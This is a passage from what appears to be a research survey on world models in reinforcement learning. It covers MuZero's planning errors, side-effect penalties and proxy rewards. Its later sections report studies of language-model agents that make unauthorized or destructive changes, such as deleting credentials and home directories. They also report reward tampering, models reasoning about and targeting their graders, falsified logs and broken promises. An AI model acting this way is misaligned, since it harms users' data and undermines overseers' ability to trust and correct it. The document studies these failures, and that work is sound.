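In MuZero's search, the bonus for trying an action is proportional to its prior probability. The network learns this prior from the agent's past searches, so the prior is higher for actions the agent usually takes, which are also the ones for which the model's predictions are most accurate.

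Suppose the prior assigns a probability of 0.98 to the corridor and 0.02 to the lift. If the search starts with the corridor, and the corridor's average value stays at 0.5 on the search's scale from 0 to 1, MuZero's scoring rule first selects the lift after about 480 simulations. A search of 50 simulations, as in Atari, ends before then, so an error about the lift cannot affect its choice. In a search of 1,000 simulations, if the model wrongly gives the lift the highest value in the tree, all the remaining simulations select the lift, and it ends up with more visits than the corridor.

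He et al. checked this explanation in Cart Pole, using agents early in training. Searches that used the prior stayed closer to the network's preferred actions than searches without it, and the model's errors along the simulated paths were smaller. But staying close to the familiar policy also limits what planning can achieve, because the search will seldom find a much better policy.

The prior also protects the search from errors in the value network. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) replaced the tree search in trained MuZero agents with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the prior. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the real simulator, which makes no errors about what follows from an action. In Sokoban, a search just deep enough to compare the five possible moves did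 much worse than the network's policy without any search. The remaining source of error was the value network, which had learned little about the states that follow unusual moves.

### What planning adds after training

Hamrick and colleagues also measured how much MuZero gains from search in eight tasks, including Go, Sokoban, Atari games and simulated robots. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy got 0% and full MuZero got 100%. Agents that used search throughout training but not in the final test reached a median of 90.3%, so search during the test added only about ten points. It made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing itself upright.

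Increasing search to 625 simulations per move, several times the usual number, lowered the median score across the tasks tested by 4.7 points. Compounding errors in the model could be a cause. But replacing the learned model with the real simulator raised the score by only about two points, so a better model helped little on familiar tasks. The network's policy may already have been close to the best it could be.

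New situations are a better test of planning. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man, then gave them mazes of a different kind. Search with the learned model helped slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Search with the real simulator helped more, but the agents still did much worse than agents trained on the new mazes, so correct dynamics were not enough when the policy and value function did not fit those mazes.

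### Looking inside the latent states

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) examined how far MuZero's predicted latent states drift from the encodings of real observations. They trained agents on Cart Pole and Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They encoded every real state along a successful path, then encoded only the first state and let the model predict the rest from the same actions. The two paths through latent space often ended up in completely different regions.

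Different codes can still give the same predictions, so the mismatch alone doesn't show that the model is wrong. De Vries and colleagues also tested agents that received real observations only at intervals and had to rely on their models in between. All of them still solved Mountain Car with ten steps between observations. One agent, trained with an added loss that pulled predicted states towards the codes of real ones, still solved it with 200 steps between observations, the maximum length of an episode. These results come from a single run, but they show that a latent model can stay accurate for a long time along a route the agent knows.

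The added loss is an early form of the consistency loss that later systems use. It sped up learning on Mountain Car, where rewards are rare, but had no clear benefit on Cart Pole.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained a decoder alongside MuZero to turn its latent states into pictures of the game. They used 9×9 Go, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The Atari agents also trained with a consistency loss. For positions like those in the agents' recent games, the decoded boards were accurate and the Atari images were mostly right. For positions from the start of training, which the final agents no longer reached, the decoder added blurry stones to the boards and left out bricks, ghosts and balls from the Atari images.

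The predicted states also became less accurate with each step. In the board games they still followed the real game after long sequences of moves, but in Atari they went wrong soon after the five steps used in training.

Guei and colleagues argue that MuZero plays well despite inaccurate value estimates because its search averages many of them. In Go, some estimates were too high and others too low, so the average was much more accurate than a single estimate. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed within a narrow range. These errors were measured along the moves that agents had made in real games. On unfamiliar moves, the estimates may all be too high or all be too low, in which case averaging would not remove the error.

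Their tests of larger searches are consistent with this. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

### Do consistency losses solve the problem?

A consistency loss, like the rest of MuZero's training, compares predictions only with what followed the actions in the data. It can improve accuracy on other actions only if it helps the network generalize. He et al. expect that it might do so when data are scarce, but they did not test this, and they caution against applying their results directly to models with extra losses. In Guei et al.'s Breakout agents, the consistency loss made the decoded images much clearer but did not clearly improve the score.

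TD-MPC2, which also has a consistency loss, uses a planner to choose actions during training, but its value network estimates how well a separate policy network would do. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) found that the planner performed much better than the policy network in difficult movement tasks. The values that the planner adds at the end of each simulated sequence are therefore estimates for a weaker policy than the one the agent follows.

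*TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) reports that this mismatch makes the learned values persistently too high. The policy network tends to output actions that the planner's data don't cover, the value network overestimates them, and the planner amplifies the error. The paper's remedy is to keep the learned policy close to the actions in the data, which takes fewer than ten extra lines of code. Like MuZero's prior, this makes the agent rely less on predictions that no data support.

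### When a model ranks policies in the wrong order

All these experiments concern particular agents. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether an imperfect model can ever be safe from exploitation. It compares two transition kernels with the same states, actions and rewards. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of a policy in the real environment and $\tilde{J}(\pi)$ its expected reward according to the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

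$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde{J}(\pi') > \tilde{J}(\pi).$$

In the earlier example of a light on the wall, the model in which the light is frozen ranks two policies in the wrong order. When the robot is far from its goal and the light is blue, the policy "go only when the light is red" has a true value of 6.57, but its value in the model is 0. A policy of going with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever the colour, is worth 4.74 in both the real environment and the model.

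The main theorem says that such pairs are almost unavoidable. It assumes finitely many states and actions and a set of policies that contains an open set, which means that around some policy in the set, every small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. Then one of three things must be true:

- the model or the environment gives every policy in the set the same value;
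- the model and the environment rank all the policies identically;
- the model is exploitable.

The proof is based on how the two values change as the action probabilities change. If some small adjustment raises one value and lowers the other, then making that adjustment and making its opposite produce two policies that form an exploitable pair. The paper proves that if no such adjustment exists anywhere in the open set, the two rankings agree on every policy.

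The theorem also covers the set of all policies whose value is within a given distance of the best, however small, so considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem. It doesn't cover finite sets, such as the set of all deterministic policies. For these, the paper leaves open which conditions would guarantee that a useful but imperfect model can avoid exploitation.

The definition is much stricter than most planners need, because a model fails it by ranking a single pair of policies wrongly, whether or not a planner would choose the worse one. The frozen light, for example, does not stop a planner from finding the best policy. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to MuZero, whose model predicts its own rewards and has its own latent states.

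A second result ignores small reversals. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest amount of probability that the model misplaces for any state and action. The paper proves that the model and the environment can't disagree about a pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each, as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

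The left-hand side is roughly the number of steps ahead at which rewards still matter. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it is 10, and we can rule out reversals larger than 1 only if the model misplaces at most 1.2% of the probability. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 100, and the limit drops to about 0.01%.

Since $\delta$ is the largest error over all states and actions, one action the agent has never tried can make the guarantee useless. If the model is completely wrong about that action, $\delta$ is 1 and the formula allows a horizon of only $1 + \varepsilon$ steps.

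### What fresh data can correct

MuZero keeps collecting data as it learns, which corrects many of the errors that planning exploits. If the parcel robot overestimates the lift, it will try the lift, see how often that fails and train on the result. The comparison of models and policies by He and colleagues fits this account, because once an agent was following a later policy, its model had become more accurate about that policy than about the others.

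*Dream-MPC* (2026) gives more direct evidence from a simulated dog-running task. It had two versions of TD-MPC2 estimate the value of a much stronger agent's behaviour. The estimates from the version trained without a planner were far too low and almost the same for every episode. The version whose planner chose actions during training also underestimated the value, but by much less, especially where the rewards were modest. The planner's random samples had apparently led the agent to try actions its policy network would have missed.

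Underestimates are harder to correct than overestimates. Suppose a repair raises the lift's chance of reaching the desk from 25% to 95%. Always taking the lift is now worth about 17.3 from the mail room, compared with 15 for the corridor. A robot whose model still values the lift at 13 has no reason to try it, so it never collects the data that would correct the model. MuZero reduces this risk by adding random noise to the prior during training, which makes it try some unpromising actions. R-Max, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites, goes further by directing the agent towards whatever it is uncertain about.

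Fresh data also can't help an agent that must learn from a fixed set of recordings, such as a medical system trained on past treatments. If the planner overestimates a treatment that doctors never used, no new result will correct the error. One response is to make the model pessimistic. MOReL, which the paper also cites, sends uncertain actions to an added state that the agent can't leave, so that the planner avoids them.

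Even an agent that can collect new data has to make a mistake before learning from it. A robot that wrongly predicts a safe route down the stairs may break on its first attempt. If its training ends before its surroundings change, new experience won't correct its model.

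## Side effects on variables the model leaves out

An agent can keep damaging something its model leaves out, because the model makes no predictions about it that new data could correct. Researchers call this kind of unintended damage a side effect. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, which smeared the mess around the house.

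### A vase on the shortest path

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a room as quickly as possible. A vase on the shortest path will break if the agent walks into it.

Suppose the room has two rows of three squares. The robot starts at one end of the bottom row, the goal is at the other end, and the vase is between them. The robot can't move diagonally. Reaching the goal completes the errand and earns 10, but the robot can still move around the room afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight takes two steps and is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Going around takes four steps and is worth $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$.

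A full model of the room has 11 states: five with the vase intact, since the robot can't enter the vase's square without breaking it, and six with the vase broken. Neither the reward nor the robot's movements depend on the vase, so bisimulation merges "intact" with "broken" and leaves six states, one for each square. The failure then happens in four steps:

1. The planner compares 9 with 7.29 and chooses to go straight.
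2. The vase breaks. The model's only prediction was that the robot would be in the middle square, which is correct, so training has no error to reduce.
3. If somebody asks the robot what it changed, it can report only its own position, because that is all its states record.
4. A penalty for breaking the vase can't be written in terms of the model's states, because "intact" and "broken" are the same state.

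The designers could deduct points whenever the robot breaks a vase, but the robot could connect the loss only with the square where it happened. If somebody then moved the vase, the robot would keep avoiding the old square and would break the vase in its new place. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that when feedback comes from outside, the agent may only need to observe the conditions that trigger the damage. An agent that has to identify side effects by itself needs much broader knowledge.

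### Ignorance and indifference

A robot with the full model and the same reward also goes straight. Unlike the robot with the merged model, it predicts that the vase will break. But its reward doesn't count the vase, so going straight still scores higher, 9 compared with 7.29.

The two robots behave identically until the reward changes. If the designers announce a penalty of 5 for breaking the vase, the indifferent robot can recalculate at once and go around, because going straight is now worth 4. The ignorant robot can't make this calculation until it learns that there is a vase.

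Missing knowledge can cause problems even when the objective is right. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the street. The cars were right not to hit the birds, but they lacked the knowledge that edging forward would startle the birds into moving.

An agent can also know about the damage without knowing that anyone minds. In another of their examples, a robot observes that it has scratched a wall but isn't aware that this is undesirable, because its model includes the wall but not the owner's wishes.

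### Penalties for lost options

Designers can't list everything an agent might break. Krakovna and colleagues instead penalize the agent for making states of the world harder to reach. They subtract $\beta\, d$ from the reward at each step, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and

$$d(s;b) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(b;y) - R(s;y),\, 0\big).$$

$s$ is the current state and $b$ is the baseline, the state the agent would be in if it had done nothing instead of its last action. $R(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$. In the simplest version, for a room without randomness, it is 1 if the agent can ever reach $y$ from $x$ and 0 otherwise. The penalty is called relative reachability, and its formula has no term for vases.

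In the full model, the robot can reach all 11 states while the vase is intact, but only six once it is broken. Breaking it therefore has a penalty of $5/11 \approx 0.45$. In the merged model, the robot can always reach all six states. With $\beta = 5$, the two models give:

| | Full model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty $d$ for going straight | 0.45 | 0 |
| Penalty $d$ for going around | 0 | 0 |
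| Total value of going straight | 6.73 | 9 |
| Total value of going around | 7.29 | 7.29 |

The robot with the full model goes around. The robot with the merged model goes straight, however large $\beta$ is.

To compute the penalty, the agent must know much more than it needs for its errand. For each state $y$, $R(x;y)$ is the value function for the additional goal of reaching $y$. The agent needs 11 such functions in the room. In the building with ten pictures it would need 2,048, with about 4.2 million values in total.

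The baseline adds another demand, because the agent has to know what would happen if it didn't act. Krakovna and colleagues show why simpler baselines fail. If the agent compares the present with the starting state, it has a reason to take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. If it compares the present with a world in which it never acted, it may rescue a vase from a belt, collect its reward and put the vase back, because the vase would have broken in that world. Comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at the last step avoids both problems. But to count delayed damage, such as putting a vase on a belt that will drop it two steps later, the agent also has to predict how the belt moves.

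Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested a related method called attainable utility preservation (AUP), which replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, the agent learns how much reward it could still collect after an action and after doing nothing. The penalty is the average size of the difference, so gains count as well as losses. The agent doesn't need an explicit transition kernel, but with enough independent auxiliary rewards the learned values would determine one, as added errands did earlier.

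### The SafeLife experiment

Researchers first tested AUP in grid worlds with a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. In Turner and colleagues' tasks, the agent earns rewards for creating gray cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Like the vase, the green cells do not affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how much the final green patterns differ from those that would have formed without the agent.

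Turner and colleagues' agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps. They used what it saw to train a network that compressed each view of the grid into a single number, and that number became the only auxiliary reward. They compared this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Reward, compared with the unpenalized agent's |
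|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Create gray cells, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Create gray cells, yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

A simpler penalty for every changed cell often protected the green patterns better in the three tasks where nothing changed by itself. But in the task with random yellow cells, an agent with that penalty usually earned no reward. The tests used the same levels as training. Adding more auxiliary rewards didn't bring the improvement Turner and colleagues expected.

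The compressing network learned from the whole view, including the green cells, without using the task's reward. If it had learned only what the reward depended on, it could have given intact and destroyed green patterns the same number. AUP would then not have penalized the agent for destroying the patterns.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalizes AUP by replacing the auxiliary values with any scoring functions and adjusting the strength of the penalty during use. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

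### When everything draws on the same resources

The robot breaks the vase only because it is in the way, but in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a case where optimizing an incomplete reward systematically damages what the reward omits. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but the agent's reward includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on the same limited resources. Once those resources are used up, the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

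Their example is a system that recommends content. People value ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below zero:

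| | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system helps at first, then does harm, while its reward rises throughout.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could lower one further and use the freed resources to raise something the reward counts. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which true utility must eventually fall below any given level. Loosely, the conditions are that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result holds for any fixed reward that leaves something out and any algorithm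 that fully optimizes that reward. In the example, the floor of zero limits the loss.

The vase shares no resources with the robot's errand, so if it stood in a corner, it would survive however hard the robot optimized. When omitted things do share resources with the task, more optimization eventually does more damage to them, wherever they are.

Shared resources also change what the agent's model must contain. In the recommender, how much more revenue can rise depends on how much diversity is left to give up. An agent that reaches maximum revenue by planning must therefore track diversity in some form, though perhaps only as free places in a list of recommendations. It sacrifices diversity more because its objective gives diversity no value than because its model lacks information about it.

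One remedy in the paper is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in reward is also a gain in true utility. But an agent can deliberately hold an attribute constant only if it can track that attribute. In the other remedy, people revise the reward at regular intervals. The paper proves that this can increase true utility, at least for small changes, if each new reward includes the attributes people currently care about most and the agent doesn't waste resources. This remedy requires no change to the agent's model, but people have to notice the damage themselves.

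### What an ignorant agent cannot plan

Leaving a variable out also has a safety advantage, because an agent can't plan to exploit something its model doesn't contain. Suppose a locked door blocks a robot's route, and the sound of a vase breaking would bring somebody to open it. A robot with a full model might break a vase on purpose to get through, but it couldn't consider this plan if its model left out vases.

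This protection is limited. If breaking the vase helps the robot earn its reward, the designers can leave the vase out of the model only if they accept worse performance. The robot can also learn by trial and error to take a path that breaks the vase, without ever representing the vase. If it once broke a vase by accident and reached its goal sooner, it may learn to value the vase's square more highly.

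### Which failure occurs in language-model agents

Language models learn about vases from general text, whatever task they are later given, so a lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation for the damage they cause. The best evidence comes from experiments that test a model's knowledge and behavior in the same situation.

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li et al., 2025) describes three tests built from 328 recorded cases in which an agent had done something risky, such as deleting files to free disk space without checking whether they mattered. Every model identified the risk more than 98% of the time when asked about a short description of the action. When shown the full record, the models identified it 60.3% to 88.4% of the time. When they had to continue the task from just before the risky action, they acted safely only 4.8% to 25.6% of the time.

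The models therefore had the relevant knowledge, but they may not have used it to predict the damage as they acted. The evidence is also limited because the cases were ones where agents had already gone wrong, most of the models date from 2024, and a language model judged the results.

Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SafetyALFRED*, separated failures of perception from failures to act. They placed hazards in simulated kitchens, such as a phone in a sink, and tested eleven models. The best was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they tried on only 100 examples:

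| | From images alone | With a written description of the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the hazard | 52.5% | 92.5% |
| Chose an action that removed it | 33.1% | 60.1% |

From images alone, the model failed to recognize nearly half of the hazards. With the description, most of the remaining failures happened after the model had recognized the hazard. The agents had not created these hazards, so the test measures whether they prevent harm rather than whether they cause it.

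There is a third possibility besides ignorance and indifference. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) points out that a model can predict a hazard correctly and then produce a plan for dealing with it that the robot can't carry out.

Other studies measure the damage without testing what the models expected. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on tasks such as putting down a knife near a child, without telling them which actions were dangerous. The best planner failed to find a workable plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but its plans were dangerous for about 28%. In a larger set of tasks, dangerous choices were more common when the safe plan needed more extra steps, as the detour around the vase does. Models that were indifferent to the danger would produce this pattern, but a longer safe plan may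 also be harder to think of.

Agents that work with files and office software can cause side effects like the broken vase. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to tidy a folder that contained the only copy of some login credentials, and three of the four products deleted the credentials. On paired tasks, when they removed a passage that told the agent what it was allowed to do, the rate at which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, went beyond the request rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The files were the same in both versions, so the difference can't be explained by a lack of information about the files; the missing information was about the user's wishes. Qu and colleagues add that when the limits are stated, an agent may match its actions to the text instead of working out what is permitted.

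*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models the complete starting state of an email, calendar and ticket system in text, so nothing they might affect was hidden. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Most of the runs that met the goal but included unauthorized changes involved ambiguous requests, which the models had been told to ask about first. When the request was clear, the models made unauthorized changes in 4.1% of the runs that met the goal. The study counts all breaches of permission, whether or not they did any harm.

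Such rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *SNARE* (2026) reports unauthorized actions on 19.5% of harmless coding requests. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) uses 90 tasks written to test whether agents pursue goals regardless of safety, feasibility or context, and reports that nine models did so 80.8% of the time on average.

The most direct evidence of indifference comes from the internal activity of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The company's analysis indicates that the model represents these actions as transgressions while it carries them out. This is Anthropic's own interpretation, and a model could recognize that an action breaks a rule without predicting what the action will destroy.

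In a statement quoted by nocode.tech, OpenAI attributed similar behaviour in its model GPT-5.6 Sol to a mixture of overeagerness and reading the user's instructions too permissively. But wrong predictions also cause some damage. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, said that the model had deleted users' home directories by mistake while trying to set up a temporary one. Agents can also lack relevant information because they don't look for it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents tend to make changes before reading the parts of a program that those changes depend on.

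Tang and colleagues also tested remedies that draw on knowledge the model already has. Adding safety instructions raised DeepSeek-R1's share of safe actions from 15.6% to 69.2%, but Llama 3.1 70B's only from 4.9% to 16.5%. They then had a second copy of the same model check each proposed action, using a short summary of the situation. This raised the share of safe actions to between 45.4% and 79.6%, depending on the model, without further training.

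## Whether reward-optimizing agents must model their own reward process

A value-equivalent model must include the reward, because values are sums of rewards, but it can leave out a vase that the reward doesn't depend on. In practice, some mechanism issues the reward, such as a scanner that logs deliveries, a program that runs tests on an agent's code, or a second neural network that scores answers. An agent might be able to predict its reward without representing this mechanism.

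### Two models of the same reward

Suppose the scanner at the desk adds an entry to a record for each parcel, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for each new entry. At every step the robot can idle, work (which delivers one parcel), or edit the record (which adds two entries without moving a parcel). The discount factor is 0.8.

In the work model, the reward depends on parcels delivered, while in the record model it depends on entries in the record, which actually determine the reward.

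| Policy | Value in the work model | Value in the record model |
|---|---|---|
| Always work | 5 | 5 |
| Toss a coin between working and idling | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Work, but edit on one step in 100 | 4.95 | 5.05 |
| Always edit | 0 | 10 |

The two models agree on every policy that never edits, so training data without edits cannot distinguish them. If the model has to be properly value equivalent (PVE) for all policies, the work model fails.

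That requirement is weaker than it sounds, because to get the values right a model only has to predict a reward of 2 for editing, even if it is wrong about the reason. For example, a third model, in which editing the record makes two parcels appear on the desk and the reward counts parcels, also gives every policy its correct value.

The model must include the mechanism once the mechanism has its own state that affects later rewards. Suppose that editing instead changes the scanner's setting, earns nothing on that step, and makes the scanner add two entries at every later step whatever the robot does. Idling forever is then worth 0 before the change and 10 after it, so the model needs a variable for the scanner's setting. From the normal setting, editing is worth $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, compared with 5 for working. If a caretaker sometimes resets the scanner, the model also needs any variables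 that predict her visits.

Suppose a record determines an agent's reward. Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that an agent able to bring about any state of that record must know how its actions change it. But the goals in the theorem don't involve rewards, so the theorem doesn't require the agent to know that its reward depends on the record.

### Why an advanced agent might test the record

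Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would consider two models of what determines its reward and find out which is right. In their example, a box displays a number that reflects how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's data fit both the hypothesis that the reward follows the number on the box and the hypothesis that it follows whatever the camera sees. The agent could test them by holding a sheet of paper with a high number in front of the camera. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, because the reward always follows what the camera sees.

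The argument needs several assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at thinking up hypotheses about its environment.
- It weighs the costs and benefits of learning, and acts on the result.
- It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis about the mechanism.
- Testing the hypotheses costs little.
- Its actions are varied enough for it to interfere with the mechanism, and it can get past people who try to stop it.

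For the robot with the simple record, whether to test depends heavily on how much it would lose by testing. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to the record model, and suppose a single edit would show which model is right. If the work model is right, the robot loses 1 by not working for a step. If the record model is right, it can edit forever and gain $10 - 5 = 5$. The test is therefore worthwhile when $5q > 1 - q$, or $q > 1/6$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the possible gain is 100, so a robot this patient should run the test if $q$ is above about 1%, even if it is nearly certain that its reward is for parcels.

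If staff reliably switch the robot off after any edit, editing becomes the worse choice, because one edit earns at most 2, while working forever at the higher discount factor is worth 100. Cohen and colleagues therefore need the assumption about getting past people, and their conclusion doesn't apply to agents with only a few harmless actions.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019; journal version 2021) gives a causal account of the same problem. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show how the agent's action, the state of the world and the reward function affect the reward. An agent that maximizes reward has a reason to influence anything on a path from its action to the reward.

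Two such paths bypass the delivery of parcels. In one, the robot could rewrite the scanner's program so that each parcel counts double, which Everitt and colleagues call reward function tampering. In the other, it could change what the program receives by carrying the same parcel past the scanner repeatedly, which they call tampering with the reward function's input.

The designer can block the first path, rewriting the scanner's program, by making the agent score every predicted future with the current reward function. The robot would then gain nothing by rewriting the program, because the current program would still determine the score. This doesn't block the second path, passing a parcel through the scanner twice, because the current program also counts that parcel twice. To block the second path, the reward has to depend on where the agent believes the parcels are instead of on the scanner's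 readings.

Both remedies require a richer model than value equivalence does. The agent has to represent that the current program could change and that parcels are distinct from entries. MuZero's loss trains a model to predict whatever reward arrives, which does not require either distinction.

### Reward as the cause of a policy

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputes the idea that agents trained by reinforcement learning will pursue reward. A policy-gradient method, a common form of model-free learning, makes actions more probable if they led to high reward. Training uses the reward to adjust the network, but the network need not receive the reward as an input or represent it. The network may instead learn to pursue something that coincided with reward during training, such as parcels on desks.

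Such a method also learns nothing from actions the agent never takes. If the robot edits by accident on one step in a thousand, it has a 61% chance of getting through 500 steps without an edit. During that time, each rewarded delivery makes work more likely and edits rarer. If it does edit, the reward of 2 makes another edit more likely, and in time it may do nothing else. The robot needs no model of the record to tamper in this way, only a table that lists "edit", so tampering is poor evidence that an agent represents its reward process.

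Turner's definition of a reward optimizer covers an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward, whether or not it represents reward explicitly.

In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods. It does not cover agents that choose actions by predicting their rewards, such as Cohen and colleagues' agent. The two arguments are mostly about different agents, so both could be right.

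Language models are a harder case. Developers usually train them with policy gradients, but only after pretraining on text that discusses rewards, graders and cheating. Turner originally argued, among other things, that an agent would have to start seeking reward early in training, before it could know what reward was. He has dropped that argument because of pretraining and now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. He also points out that most of what people call reward hacking is unintended solutions, such as code that prints the answers a test expects. An agent can learn to write such code without optimizing for reward.

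*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) argues that training across many environments may reinforce a general strategy of working out what the grader wants, rather than just isolated tricks, because that strategy scores well in almost any environment. Training can't easily remove the strategy, because an agent that correctly predicts the grader gets the same reward as one that does what its developers intended.

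### What trained models represent about their graders

In an early experiment designed to encourage tampering, Denison and colleagues (2024, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*) trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious forms of gaming, beginning with flattery. They then gave the model access to the code that computed its reward. It altered that code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials, so the gaming it had learned did generalize to tampering, but rarely.

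In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that rewarding a model for cheating in training also made it behave worse on prompts unlike those it had trained on. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable partly prevented this. Højmark and colleagues take the result as a sign that such models treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. The evidence is indirect, because a model could generalize from cheating to other bad behaviour without representing a grader.

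More recent studies look for references to the grader in the model's reasoning. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, 2026) studied OpenAI's o3 during capabilities training, before any safety training. It uses "metagaming" for reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lie outside the scenario the model is given. Metagaming became more common during training, both in alignment tests and in difficult engineering tasks. In one scenario it rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model also searched its environment more often for a grader it assumed was there.

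Later alignment training had mixed effects on how often the model reasoned this way:

| Scenario | Before alignment training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| A test where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |

Along with the drop in the second row, falsified logs fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model in that row stopped thinking about graders or only stopped writing about them. Such reasoning is also less common in ordinary use than in these scenarios. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns.

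These models often guess wrongly about what is being graded, and they can mention a grader without trying to satisfy it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) therefore codes separately whether a model's reasoning mentions the grader and whether it gives the grader as a reason to answer. In other tests, reported in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), models very rarely wrote that they were being evaluated, though the paper treats this as a lower bound on how often they were aware of it.

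### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tested whether beliefs about the grader affect what a model does. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewards one style of code and the user prefers another. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. If $R$ is how often a copy writes in the first style, the measure is

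$$R(\text{grader wants it, user does not}) - R(\text{user wants it, grader does not}).$$

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preferences over users' preferences. It is important to test cases where the two conflict, because a model that learned only the grader's preferences might attribute them to users too.

The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader in three of four tests.

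They then applied it to four versions of o3, saved at different points in its capabilities training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training, whether the grader was compared with the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

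In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents set a grader that rewards finishing the task against leaders who want honesty, or the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
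| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

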